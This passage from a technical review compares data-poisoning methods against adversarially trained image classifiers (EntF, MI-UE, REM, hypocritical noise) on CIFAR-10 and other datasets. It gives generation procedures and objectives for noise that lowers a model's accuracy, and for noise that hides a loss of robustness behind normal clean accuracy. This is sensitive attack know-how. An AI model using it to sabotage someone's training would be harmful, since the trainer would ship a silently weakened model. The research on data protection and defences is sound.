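The poison budget must exceed the training budget only for noise that works by making the data linearly separable. A network can also fail on data that no linear classifier separates, so other noise may still do damage when the two budgets are equal. In experiments by Zhu, Yu and Gao, even adversarial training at 16/255, twice the poison budget, gave 62.78% accuracy on Region-16 and only 53.34% on REM.

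## The case that poisons lower accuracy even when the budgets are equal

In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) dispute the consensus that poisons hardly harm adversarial training once the training budget is at least as large as the poison budget.

Good evidence supported the consensus. None of the six poisons that Tao and colleagues tested at equal budgets lowered accuracy by more than 2.34 points. More recently, Zhu, Miao and colleagues adversarially trained networks on data containing eight established kinds of noise, with the poison and training budgets both at 8/255. Accuracy ranged from 82.70% to 85.99%, compared with a clean reference of 85.10%.

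With the same two budgets, Wen and colleagues lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.31 points. They report that this is seven times the effect of existing methods, which implies that the best earlier method lowered it by about two points.

### Entangled features

Most earlier poisons give the network a pattern that predicts the label only in the training images. That pattern keeps the classes well separated. Wen and colleagues' poison, entangled features (EntF), instead makes the classes overlap, so that the images become less useful for learning anything.

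A network's last layer is a linear classifier, and the numbers that feed into it are the image's features. Write them as $g(x)$. The protector makes the noise in four steps:

1. Adversarially train a reference model on the clean images.
2. Average the features of all the images in each class $k$ to get the class centroid $\mu_k$.
3. Use PGD to find noise within the poison budget that moves each image's features relative to a centroid.
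4. Release the altered images with their correct labels.

The third step has two variants, which Li and colleagues set out in their survey. EntF-push moves each image away from the centroid of its own class $y$, and EntF-pull moves it towards the centroid of the nearest other class $y'$:

$$\text{push:}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_p}\|g(x+\delta)-\mu_y\|,\qquad \text{pull:}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_p}\|g(x+\delta)-\mu_{y'}\|.$$

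If the nearest class to cats is dogs and vice versa, EntF-pull draws the two groups into each other. EntF-push doesn't move images toward a particular class, but an image that leaves its own class tends to end up among other classes.

Adversarial training discards fragile features, so the reference model has to be adversarially trained, as it does for ADVIN, the noise that Wang, Wang and Wang designed. ADVIN needs a fixed wrong class for every label because it makes the network learn a false rule, whereas EntF-pull can move images toward the closest class because it only has to make the true rule less distinct.

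In *(Un)Trustworthy Data in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wen (2024) credits Zhengyu Zhao with the original idea of poisoning adversarial training to weaken the trained model's robustness. Wen then developed the stronger attack, which targets accuracy.

### Why a matching budget leaves room for damage

The Gaussian model of Tao and colleagues has one strong feature and many weak ones. Adding features of medium strength shows how noise can lower accuracy even when the poison and adversarial-training budgets are equal.

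The strong feature still has a mean of 1 and every feature still has a standard deviation of 1, but the 10,000 other features now each have a mean of 0.03. With a poison budget of 0.02, the protector moves each of these 10,000 features towards the wrong class, which lowers its mean in the training data from 0.03 to 0.01. As before, adversarial training shrinks every mean by the training budget and uses what remains as the weights.

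| Training budget | Clean reference (%) | Trained on the noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| 0.005 | 99.9 | 98.7 |
| 0.01 | 99.9 | 84.1 |
| 0.02 (equal to the poison budget) | 99.8 | 84.1 |
| 0.03 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

At equal budgets, adversarial training on clean data keeps the middling features with a weight of $0.03-0.02=0.01$. On poisoned data it discards them, because the noise lowers their mean to 0.01, which is below the training budget of 0.02. The model loses almost 16 points of accuracy as a result. In general, a feature with mean $m$ survives on clean data if $m>\varepsilon_a$, but on data with this noise only if $m>\varepsilon_a+\varepsilon_p$. The protector can therefore remove features whose means lie between these two limits.

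The same noise barely affects standard training. The features are weaker but still predict the correct label, and 10,000 of them are enough for the model to learn. EntF shows a similar pattern on photographs. Zhu, Miao and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by 2.49 points under standard training, to 91.96%, and by 9.38 points under adversarial training at 8/255. The loss under standard training is small enough to count as restored learning by the three-point standard, which doesn't fit well with Wen and colleagues' statement that entangled features make the data less useful with or without adversarial training.

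The Gaussian calculation is only an analogy for deep networks, since nobody has shown that their features divide so neatly. But it does establish that the consensus does not follow from the mathematics. In the equal-budget row, the model's accuracy under the worst perturbation of the poisoned inputs is 83.6%. The risk bound guarantees that clean accuracy is at least this high, and it is 84.1%.

### What the loss is worth in images

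Wen and colleagues equate the 13.31-point drop in accuracy from their poison with discarding 83% of the training data, which would leave about 8,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images.

Fu and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 at 8/255 on clean subsets of various sizes. They did this for another purpose, but their measurements allow a check here.

| Clean training images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
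| 50,000 | 84.79 |
| 40,000 | 83.25 |
| 30,000 | 81.54 |
| 20,000 | 79.29 |
| 10,000 | 73.21 |

Subtracting 13.31 points from a reference of about 85% leaves just under 72%, slightly below the accuracy the network reached with 10,000 clean images, so the two estimates agree well. A moderate loss of accuracy corresponds to a large loss of data because a network gains most of its accuracy on ten classes from the first few thousand images.

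Wen and colleagues also report that the effect occurs when the training budget exceeds the poison budget, when only part of the dataset is poisoned, and when the trainer uses a network architecture the protector did not anticipate. It persisted against ensembles of defences and against adaptive defences, which the trainer designs with the noise in mind. They also ran tests on larger datasets and with other forms of adversarial training at equal budgets.

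The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Zhu, Miao and colleagues measured a loss of 9.38 points, about four fewer than the original figure. By the table above, a loss that size would be roughly equivalent to removing three quarters of the data. They don't say whether they used EntF-push or EntF-pull, which might account for the difference.

### MI-UE: packing each class together

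Zhu, Miao and colleagues designed their method, MI-UE, to do almost the reverse of EntF. It pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart. They chose this approach because of a theorem that links tightly packed classes to low mutual information between the poisoned and clean features, which means the poisoned features reveal little about the clean ones.

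Let $z_j$ be the features of noisy image $j$, and let $s_{jk}$ be the cosine similarity of $z_j$ and $z_k$, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each image in a batch, the noise minimises

$$\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\sum_{k:\,y_k\neq y_j}e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}{\sum_{k:\,y_k=y_j}e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}\right)+\zeta\,\ln\!\Big(1+\sum_{k}\|z_j-z_k\|_2\Big),$$

with $\tau=0.1$ and $\zeta=0.1$.

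The fraction compares an image's similarity to other classes with its similarity to its own. A batch of 512 CIFAR-10 images contains about nine images from other classes for each one from the same class. If all the features pointed in the same direction, the fraction would be 9 and the first term would be $\ln 10=2.30$. With similarities of 0.5 within the class and 0.3 outside it, the term falls to 0.80. With similarities of 1 and 0, it is about 0.0004. The small $\tau$ makes the loss sensitive to modest differences in angle.

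The second term shrinks the distances between features. Its stated aim is to tighten each class, but the printed formula sums over the whole batch, including other classes. The term has little effect in practice. Under standard training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 9.95% with both terms, 10.09% without the distance term and 51.65% without the similarity term. Raising $\zeta$ to 10 makes the method much less effective, and accuracy rises to 45.90%.

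The protector alternates between a source model and the noise, as for EM, but the two now minimise different losses:

1. Start with no noise.
2. Train the source model on the noisy images with the ordinary classification loss.
3. Hold the model fixed and take ten PGD steps of 0.2/255 on each image to lower the loss above. Clip the noise to 8/255.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 100 rounds.

The noise can change by at most 2/255 per round, so it follows the source model gradually and needs at least four rounds to reach its limit. Generating the noise for CIFAR-10 takes about 3.6 hours on one GPU, about 1.5 times as long as EM.

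No part of this procedure imitates adversarial training, yet MI-UE withstands adversarial training better than REM does. That is surprising because REM lost all its protection when Liu, Xu and colleagues removed the adversary from the training of its source model. An adversarially trained source model is evidently not the only way to make noise robust. It is harder to say what makes MI-UE robust, because Zhu, Miao and colleagues tested the effect of removing parts of its loss only under standard training.

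When the budgets are equal, no noise can make the adversarial training set of CIFAR-10 linearly separable, so some other property of MI-UE must lower the accuracy.

### The methods compared across training budgets

The comparison by Zhu, Miao and colleagues is the most useful to date because it applies the same training procedure to every noise. Each noise has a budget of 8/255, and the network is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

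| Training budget | Clean reference (%) | EntF (%) | REM (%) | SEM (%) | MI-UE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 94.45 | 91.96 | 22.94 | 14.78 | 9.95 |
| 2/255 | 91.95 | 81.38 | 30.64 | 19.41 | 17.39 |
| 4/255 | 89.77 | 77.95 | 39.45 | 29.77 | 31.79 |
| 6/255 | 87.54 | 76.84 | 81.91 | 86.82 | 45.55 |
| 8/255 | 85.10 | 75.72 | 85.99 | 85.99 | 70.56 |

At equal budgets, MI-UE lowers accuracy by 14.54 points, more than EntF does. At 6/255, it reduces accuracy to 52% of the clean reference, just short of blocking. SEM is slightly stronger at 4/255 but has a negligible effect at 6/255.

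EntF does about the same moderate damage at every adversarial-training budget that Zhu, Miao and colleagues tried. Accuracy is 10.57 points below the clean reference at 2/255, 11.82 at 4/255, 10.70 at 6/255 and 9.38 at 8/255. These results contradict their description of EntF as applicable only to large training budgets and ineffective at small ones. EntF looks weak at 2/255 only next to REM and SEM, which do far more damage there.

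Several noises have the opposite limitation and work only against standard training. Accuracy after training on data with autoregressive noise rises from 17.41% to 92.45% when the trainer switches to adversarial training at 2/255, and TUE fails in the same way.

A trainer can choose the adversarial-training budget, so the fairest test of a noise is the highest accuracy the trainer can reach with any budget. For EntF that is 91.96%, reached without adversarial training. It is 92.45% for autoregressive noise, 88.14% for adversarial-example poisons, 86.82% for SEM, 85.99% for REM and 70.56% for MI-UE. Choosing the budget well takes only a few clean labelled images for validation. By this test EntF alone gives almost no protection, though it still matters as a refutation of the consensus. Wen and colleagues recognise this weakness and propose a hybrid noise that poisons both standard and adversarial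 training.

The figure for MI-UE may understate the trainer's best result, because the comparison stops at a training budget of 8/255 and accuracy was still rising there, by 25 points between 6/255 and 8/255. Training with a budget above the poison budget has helped in another case. When Zhu, Yu and Gao used single-step adversarial training on REM noise of 8/255, without augmentation, accuracy was 65.07% at a training budget of 8/255 and 72.83% at 12/255. The possible gain is limited, because larger training budgets also lower the accuracy of models trained on clean data. In the ADVIN experiments, that accuracy fell to 67.94% at 16/255, which is below the accuracy reached on MI-UE data at 8/255.

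The MI-UE results under adversarial training also cover only one dataset, one network and one poison budget. DenseNet-121 is the obvious next network to test, because REM barely protected data against it under adversarial training. MI-UE holds DenseNet-121 to 9.93% accuracy under standard training, but that is weak evidence about adversarial training, since REM also works well under standard training, at 21.87%.

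### The half-budget threshold

REM and SEM both stop blocking learning somewhere between training budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, and the comparison has no results at 5/255. Zhu, Miao and colleagues conclude that these noises work only when the training budget is less than half the poison budget, but in their table both still work at exactly half, so the threshold is a little higher.

The point at which the noise fails depends on the adversarial-training budget the protector designed it for, so the threshold is not a general rule about budgets. Fu and colleagues show this with REM noise of 16/255, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

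| Training budget | Clean reference (%) | REM for 2/255 (%) | REM for 4/255 (%) | REM for 6/255 (%) | REM for 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 31.18 | 23.52 | 26.11 | 28.31 |
| 6/255 | 86.90 | 58.37 | 40.25 | 30.93 | 31.50 |
| 8/255 | 84.79 | 72.87 | 63.49 | 46.92 | 36.37 |

At a training budget of 8/255, the same amount of noise leaves between 36% and 73% accuracy, depending on the training budget it was built for. Fu and colleagues never built REM for a training budget above half the poison budget, or tested it against one. REM noise of 8/255 built for a training budget of 6/255 might therefore work against larger training budgets than the usual version does, although the linear example suggests that it would keep only a small part of its effect.

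MI-UE still leaves an accuracy gap of 42 points when the adversarial-training budget is three quarters of the poison budget, a level at which REM and SEM almost completely fail. The limit of half the poison budget is therefore specific to existing versions of REM and SEM.

### Where published measurements disagree

The figures in the comparison above are consistent with each other, but some differ widely from earlier figures for what should be the same noise. The clearest case is the adversarial-example poison of Fowl and colleagues. At a training budget of 2/255, Zhu, Miao and colleagues report 22.48% accuracy and Fu and colleagues report 90.53%. The first figure implies that the poison blocks learning when the training budget is a quarter of the poison budget, while the second implies that it has no effect.

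The next table compares the two papers on the noises they share, always at 8/255. In the REM column from Fu and colleagues, the noise was built for 4/255.

| Training budget | Paper | Clean (%) | EM (%) | Adversarial-example poison (%) | NTGA (%) | REM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fu and colleagues | 94.66 | 13.20 | 22.51 | 16.27 | 27.09 |
| 0 | Zhu, Miao and colleagues | 94.45 | 24.17 | 11.21 | 23.11 | 22.94 |
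| 2/255 | Fu and colleagues | 92.37 | 71.43 | 90.53 | 85.13 | 30.69 |
| 2/255 | Zhu, Miao and colleagues | 91.95 | 52.81 | 22.48 | 87.87 | 30.64 |
| 4/255 | Fu and colleagues | 89.51 | 88.62 | 88.02 | 88.96 | 48.16 |
| 4/255 | Zhu, Miao and colleagues | 89.77 | 84.29 | 88.14 | 88.36 | 39.45 |

The training schedule can't be the reason, because the two papers use nearly the same one. Fu and colleagues train for 40,000 batches of 128 images, or about 102 passes through the data, and cut the learning rate after passes 41 and 82. Zhu, Miao and colleagues train for 100 passes and cut the learning rate after passes 40 and 80. Both start at a rate of 0.1.

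Augmentation can't be the reason either, because both papers use the same flips and four-pixel crops. EM does far more damage at 2/255 without augmentation, but if one paper had left it out, their clean references would also have differed noticeably. They differ by less than half a point at every budget in the table.

The two papers also differ in training. The weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, is 0.0005 in one and 0.0001 in the other. Fu and colleagues use ten PGD steps per update, while Zhu, Miao and colleagues give no number. A weak search can leave a poison intact, as the single-step results for EM showed. But either difference should also affect the other noises, and accuracy with REM is nearly the same in both papers (30.69% and 30.64%), while NTGA is only slightly less harmful in the newer one. A difference in training therefore seems unlikely to explain a 68-point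 change for a single noise.

The remaining possible explanation is the noise itself. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) identifies the main poison of Fowl and colleagues as a 250-step attack aimed at a chosen wrong class. Regenerating it with the original code gave 8.2% accuracy under standard training, close to the published 6.25%. Zhu, Miao and colleagues got a similar 11.21%. Fu and colleagues wrote their own implementation, also with 250 steps and a target class, and got 22.51%. Their formula maximises the loss for the target class, which would push images away from that class. This is probably a misprint, since they call the attack targeted, but if their code did the same, they tested a different poison.

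A difference in noise strength alone would not explain the gap. When Fu and colleagues doubled their noise to 16/255, standard training reached only 11.29% accuracy, which made their version as effective as the newer paper's. Adversarial training at 2/255 still restored accuracy to 78.01%. The two versions must differ in the kind of features they contain, but it isn't clear how from the published descriptions. Training one network on both sets of released images would settle the question.

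So far, the claim that adversarial-example poisons block learning when the training budget is a quarter of the poison budget rests on one paper and contradicts another. The disagreement seems confined to small training budgets. At a training budget of 4/255, the two papers' accuracies differ by 0.12 points, and at equal budgets, Fowl and colleagues' 83.01% is close to Zhu, Miao and colleagues' 82.70%.

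### Fifteen points and the risk bound

After adversarial training at the full poison budget, a network trained on MI-UE data misclassifies 29.44% of clean images. Tao and colleagues proved that the error on clean data is at most the adversarial error on poisoned data, so this result would contradict their theorem only if that adversarial error were below 29.44%. A ResNet-18 of this kind has an adversarial error of about 50% at 8/255 even on unpoisoned data. If the error on the poisoned data were also that high, the bound would allow clean accuracy to fall to about 50%, which is about 20 points lower than with MI-UE.

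The theorem implies that a network with 70.56% clean accuracy can correctly classify at most 70.56% of the poisoned distribution under the worst perturbation. MI-UE therefore can't both lower clean accuracy this much and be easy to fit robustly, the way EM is easy to fit under standard training. Zhu, Miao and colleagues don't report adversarial accuracy on poisoned images, so this consequence hasn't been checked.

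At 6/255 the original image can lie outside the trainer's ball, and the theorem has nothing to say about the 45.55% there.

### A tax on learning

At equal budgets, the trainer keeps 89% of the clean reference accuracy with EntF and 83% with MI-UE, both well above the 50% that counts as blocking here. The noise still lowers accuracy substantially. With MI-UE, accuracy is 23.89 points lower than with standard training on clean images. Adversarial training itself accounts for 9.35 of those points and the noise for 14.54. The trainer would do better with 10,000 clean images than with all 50,000 protected by MI-UE.

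How much that matters depends on what other data the trainer has. Fu and colleagues mixed REM-treated images with clean ones and adversarially trained at 4/255. Treating the whole dataset with REM limits accuracy to 48.16% at that budget, but with a fifth of the images left clean, accuracy was 88.09%, only 1.42 points below the clean reference. The clean fifth alone gave 79.41%, so the treated images added almost nine points. At 2/255 they added nothing, since the mixture reached 82.98% and the clean images alone reached 83.37%. Wang, Wang and Wang also found that a mixture of ADVIN-treated and clean images gave slightly higher accuracy, 80.57%, than the clean images alone.

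Even noise that blocks learning completely can thus lower accuracy only slightly, or even raise it slightly, once a trainer has some clean data. Wen and colleagues report that EntF still has an effect under partial poisoning. But a protector who controls only part of a dataset should expect, at most, to keep the trainer from benefiting from those images, and can't count on reducing the accuracy a model gains from the other images.

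## Poisons that remove test-time robustness and the larger budget they call for

So far, this report has judged poisons by their effect on clean accuracy. But a trainer building a spam filter or a car's vision system uses adversarial training for its original purpose, to keep the model working when someone alters its inputs. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) found that poisoning the training data with noise can remove much of this robustness while raising clean accuracy, when the poison and adversarial-training budgets are equal.

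They call this a stability attack. The protector now wants a high loss on clean images that someone perturbs at test time:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\xi\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_t}\ell\big(f_{\theta(\delta)}(x+\xi),y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the test budget, the largest perturbation the finished model should withstand. Trainers conventionally set the training budget equal to it. The attack matters only for adversarial training, because a model from standard training has no robustness to lose. A ResNet-18 given standard training on clean CIFAR-10 has 0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

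Tao and colleagues give the example of an organisation that releases internal data for peer assessment but doesn't want competitors to build a robust model from it. The noise doesn't help someone who wants to keep selfies out of a face-recognition system, because the resulting model recognises unaltered faces at least as well as before.

### Noise that makes fragile features look reliable

Tao and colleagues call the noise that removes test-time robustness a hypocritical perturbation. Like EM, it lowers the loss for the correct label. It does this by strengthening non-robust features already in the image. Adversarial training on clean data discards these features because the trainer's perturbations can reverse them. Once the noise has strengthened the features, the same perturbations no longer reverse them, so the model learns to rely on them. Test images lack the added noise, so a small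 perturbation reverses these features in them.

The Gaussian model from the group's 2021 paper has one strong feature with mean 1 and $d$ weak features with mean $\eta$. Hypocritical noise raises every mean by $\varepsilon_p$, and adversarial training of a linear classifier then shrinks every mean by $\varepsilon_a$. When the budgets are equal, the two shifts cancel exactly, and the classifier learns the same weights, $(1,\eta,\dots,\eta)$, as it would from standard training on clean data (Theorem 2 of the 2022 paper). More generally, adversarial training at $\varepsilon_a$ on this poisoned data is equivalent to adversarial training at $\varepsilon_a-\varepsilon_p$ on clean data.

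Under the worst test-time perturbation, a linear classifier with weights $w$ has accuracy

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon_t\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|}\right).$$

Tao and colleagues show that robust accuracy can fall below 1%, using a case with $\eta=0.01$, $\sigma=1/3$, 30,000 weak features, and a poison budget and a test budget of 0.02 each.

| Training budget | Clean data: robust accuracy (%) | Hypocritical noise: clean accuracy (%) | Hypocritical noise: robust accuracy (%) |
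|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 0.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.02 (equal to the poison budget) | 99.8 | 100.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.025 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 11.6 |
| 0.0275 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 73.1 |
| 0.03 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| 0.04 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.8 |

The trainer can't detect this loss of robustness from clean accuracy. When the poison and adversarial-training budgets are equal, clean accuracy is nearly perfect, but the model misclassifies almost every input under a perturbation of the size it was trained to resist.

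Noise towards the wrong class is harmless by this measure. Theorem 1 states that adversarial training at equal budgets still yields the robust classifier if $\eta/2\le\varepsilon_p<1/2$. The lower limit ensures that the reversed weak features, with mean $\eta-\varepsilon_p$, shrink to zero, and the upper limit keeps the strong feature from doing the same. Wrong-class noise is thus the less harmful of the two kinds by this measure, although it reduces clean accuracy more under standard training.

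### Covering the noise and the test-time perturbation together

In the earlier example of a pixel moved from 120 to 128, a training budget of 8/255 is just enough to get back to the original value. But a test-time attacker can move the original pixel down to 112, and the trainer would need a budget of 16/255 to reach that value from 128.

The general proof has the same form. Let $x'=x+\delta$ be the released image, and let $\xi$ be any perturbation within the test budget. The perturbed original is

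$$x+\xi=x'+(\xi-\delta),\qquad \|\xi-\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_t+\varepsilon_p.$$

It therefore lies in the trainer's ball whenever $\varepsilon_a\ge\varepsilon_p+\varepsilon_t$, and its loss can't exceed the maximum there. Averaging over the data gives

$$\mathcal R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f,\mathcal D;\varepsilon_t)\ \le\ \mathcal R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f,\hat{\mathcal D};\varepsilon_p+\varepsilon_t).$$

Setting $\varepsilon_t=0$ recovers the 2021 bound on clean error. Theorem 4 of Tao and colleagues covers the case where the poison and test budgets both equal $\varepsilon$, for which a training budget of $2\varepsilon$ is enough.

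| What the trainer wants to bound | Sufficient training budget | With poison and test budgets of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean inputs | $\varepsilon_p$ | 8/255 |
| Error on inputs perturbed by up to $\varepsilon_t$ | $\varepsilon_p+\varepsilon_t$ | 16/255 |

As with clean error, a trainer who knows only the released data and the budgets can't get a smaller bound. The guarantee is weak in practice because it only ensures that robust accuracy at 8/255 is at least the model's robust accuracy at 16/255 on the poisoned data, and accuracy under such large perturbations is low even with clean training data. The published proof also sums over the training images, so it doesn't by itself cover new ones.

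For some data, a smaller training budget than the general theorem's can be enough. In the Gaussian model, hypocritical noise gives the weak features a mean of $\eta+\varepsilon_p$, so a training budget of $\varepsilon_p+\eta$ removes them. By Theorem 3, any smaller budget leaves some weight on all of them. In the example, this threshold is 0.03, or one and a half times the poison budget, compared with 0.04 from the general theorem. The paper calls the threshold "necessary", but it is necessary only for removing the features completely. Because the weights shrink gradually, robust accuracy is already 73.1% at a budget of 0.0275.

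### Robust accuracy at equal budgets

To make the noise for real images, Tao and colleagues adversarially train a source model on clean data for ten passes with a budget of only 2/255. They then freeze the model and take 100 PGD steps on each image to lower the model's loss on it, keeping the noise within a poison budget of 8/255.

A source-model budget of 2/255 gave the most harmful noise of those tested, and the Gaussian model suggests why a slightly robust source model is best. At equal budgets, a feature with mean $m$ gets the weight $m$, and the worst test-time perturbation changes its mean to $m-\varepsilon_t$. The feature therefore reduces the classifier's margin by $m(\varepsilon_t-m)$. This reduction is close to zero for very fragile features, which get little weight, and for features almost strong enough to survive the perturbation, and it is greatest for features between these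 extremes.

The next table gives results for ResNet-18s adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, with the poison, training and test budgets all at 8/255. Each figure is the mean of three runs, and robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack.

| Noise | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.17 | 46.99 |
| L2C | 81.25 | 44.79 |
| EM | 83.67 | 47.25 |
| NTGA | 82.99 | 45.36 |
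| Adversarial-example poison | 77.35 | 46.13 |
| Hypocritical | 88.07 | 35.44 |
| Hypocritical, averaged over transformations | 87.60 | 32.79 |
| REM | 85.63 | 33.09 |

Hypocritical noise raises clean accuracy by 5.90 points and lowers robust accuracy by 11.55. The adversarial-example poison lowers clean accuracy by 4.82 points and robust accuracy by less than one point.

Zhu, Miao and colleagues concluded that REM and SEM lose their effect once the training budget exceeds half the poison budget. Tao and colleagues' results at equal budgets agree for clean accuracy, since the model trained on REM beats the clean reference, but that model loses 13.90 points of robust accuracy. The conclusion therefore doesn't hold for a trainer who needs robustness.

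The evidence doesn't support Tao and colleagues' claim that their noise is reliably more effective than REM. The difference under AutoAttack is 0.30 points, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.24. REM does more damage under two of the other four attacks they tried. Their noise has a clear advantage in speed, taking 36 minutes to make compared with 22.5 hours for REM.

The pattern holds on three other datasets, again with all budgets at 8/255. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

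| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no noise (%) | Clean accuracy, hypocritical (%) | Robust accuracy, no noise (%) | Robust accuracy, hypocritical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.95 | 96.06 | 50.50 | 35.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15 | 62.22 | 24.30 | 18.74 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34 | 55.92 | 18.54 | 12.53 |

Noise made with a ResNet-18 also lowers the robust accuracy of five other networks on CIFAR-10 under PGD by 12 to 14 points. One of them is DenseNet-121, whose clean accuracy REM barely lowered at half the poison budget.

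A further experiment supports the explanation by non-robust features. Tao and colleagues took one model trained on clean data and one trained on hypocritical data, and used each to perturb images slightly until the model leaned towards a randomly chosen class. They then relabelled the images with that class. The new labels look wrong to a person, so a new network can learn only from the non-robust features that the perturbation added. Networks trained on these images scored 27.46% on ordinary test images when the perturbations came from the clean model and 56.77% when they came from the poisoned one. The poisoned model had evidently learned far more from non-robust features.

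### What a larger training budget recovers

Tao and colleagues then raised the training budget against hypocritical noise of 8/255, keeping the test budget at 8/255. They also tried two variants of adversarial training, TRADES and MART, and several ways of altering the training images.

| Training on hypocritical CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 88.07 | 35.44 |
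| … with random noise | 87.62 | 36.25 |
| … with Gaussian smoothing | 83.95 | 40.07 |
| … with Cutout (masking a patch) | 88.26 | 37.61 |
| … with AutoAugment (learned augmentations) | 86.24 | 35.07 |
| Adversarial training, 14/255 | 80.00 | 48.63 |
| TRADES, 12/255 | 79.63 | 47.83 |
| MART, 14/255 | 77.29 | 47.67 |

A training budget of 14/255 raised robust accuracy slightly above the 46.99% reached on clean data at 8/255. The best training budgets were 1.5 to 1.75 times the poison budget, below the factor of two in the general theorem. Gaussian smoothing recovered less than half of the lost robustness, and the other image changes recovered little or none.

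Training at 14/255 on hypocritical data lowers clean accuracy by 8.07 points compared with training at 8/255 on the same data, but by only 2.17 points compared with training at 8/255 on clean data. These losses are surprisingly small, given that Liu and colleagues measured a fall of about 20 points on clean images when the training budget rose from 8/255 to 16/255. A possible explanation, based on the Gaussian model, is that the noise may cancel part of the training budget, so that training at 14/255 on hypocritical data resembles training with a much smaller budget on clean data.

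A trainer who uses a budget of 14/255 on data that turn out to be clean therefore takes the full loss in accuracy that this budget causes. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that finding a suitable budget takes many training runs. The trainer would also need clean images to compare those runs, because held-out images from the released set contain the same misleading features.

Mixing in clean training data quickly reduces the damage. When a fifth of CIFAR-10 was clean and the rest carried hypocritical noise, adversarial training at 8/255 gave 43.66% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 37.99% from the clean fifth alone and 50.63% from a fully clean dataset. With four fifths clean, robust accuracy was 50.56%, about the same as with fully clean data. Tao and colleagues adopt Fowl and colleagues' test, which counts a poison as effective if adding the poisoned images doesn't significantly improve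 on training with the clean subset alone. Hypocritical noise fails this test when only a fifth of the data is clean, because the poisoned images add almost six points of robust accuracy.

### Later work on robustness poisons

*Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) attacks robustness with noise that keeps the source model's loss low at each training image but makes it curve sharply nearby, so that a small change to the input raises the loss a lot. The paper measures this curvature by the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Poisoning CIFAR-10 with a budget of only 3/255 reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with standard training from 81% to 76% on clean images, from 65% to 32% under PGD, and from 60% to 41% under random Gaussian noise.

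He and colleagues conclude that ordinary adversarial training isn't a sufficient defence. They measure robustness by the average size of the smallest perturbation that fools the model, relative to the image. For PGD on the ResNet-18, this average was 1.01% after standard training on clean data, 0.57% after standard training on poisoned data and 0.78% after adversarial training on poisoned data. A training method that penalises curvature raised the average to 1.31%, but its clean accuracy was 71%, compared with 79% for adversarial training.

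These figures are weak evidence about training at 8/255. A network that withstands perturbations of 8/255 on half its test images would average at least 1.6% on this measure, so the adversarial training here was probably much weaker. He and colleagues also give no result for adversarial training on clean data, so the loss due to the poison is unknown.

*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) addresses the missing step from training images to new ones. It bounds the robust generalisation gap, the difference between a model's adversarial risk on its training set and on the distribution from which that set was drawn. Earlier bounds did not change when the protector altered the data, but this one depends on the distribution and so changes with the poison. In the paper's experiments, with a poison budget of 8/255 and a training budget of 4/255, effective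 poisons such as REM and hypocritical noise narrowed the gap on poisoned data. On CIFAR-100, stronger hypocritical noise narrowed it further while lowering robust test accuracy. A trainer who checks for overfitting on held-out released images would therefore be reassured.

Their bound also grows with the training budget, and on clean data the measured gap widened as the budget rose from 0 to 8/255. Raising the budget to cover both the noise and the test-time perturbation may therefore make the training-set guarantee less reliable for new images. Long training can add to the problem. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that, in experiments with poisons that target particular test images, the same poisoned data did more harm after robust overfitting began.

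## Whether unlearnable data works by being linearly separable

The additive and fourfold rules can determine when noise blocks learning, but only if networks fail on unlearnable data because it is linearly separable. Researchers disagree about whether this is why they fail.

### The case for linear shortcuts

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, looked for a property shared by the known kinds of noise. They trained a linear classifier to predict each CIFAR-10 image's label from its noise alone. It fitted EM, NTGA, L2C and targeted adversarial-example noise perfectly, and untargeted adversarial-example noise with 91.5% accuracy. On clean images, the same kind of classifier reached 49.9%. They concluded that the noise acts as a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is missing from clean images.

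They then made separable noise without optimising anything. Each class gets one corner of a hypercube, and each image gets a random point near its class's corner. The method copies each coordinate into an 8-by-8-pixel patch and scales the resulting noise to a Euclidean norm of about 1.3. This takes under three seconds, compared with about an hour for EM. A ResNet-18 trained on images with this noise scored 13.54% on clean images. A DenseNet-121, which learns well from images with random class-wise noise, scored 10.6%.

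The patches were essential. When Yu and colleagues instead gave every pixel its own noise value, models trained with ordinary crops and flips still reached high accuracy. This noise also clusters by class, so the result counts against their claim that separability is sufficient. A supporter of the claim could reply that a crop shifts a fine pattern out of place but hardly disturbs a coarse one, and that the data must stay separable in the form used for training.

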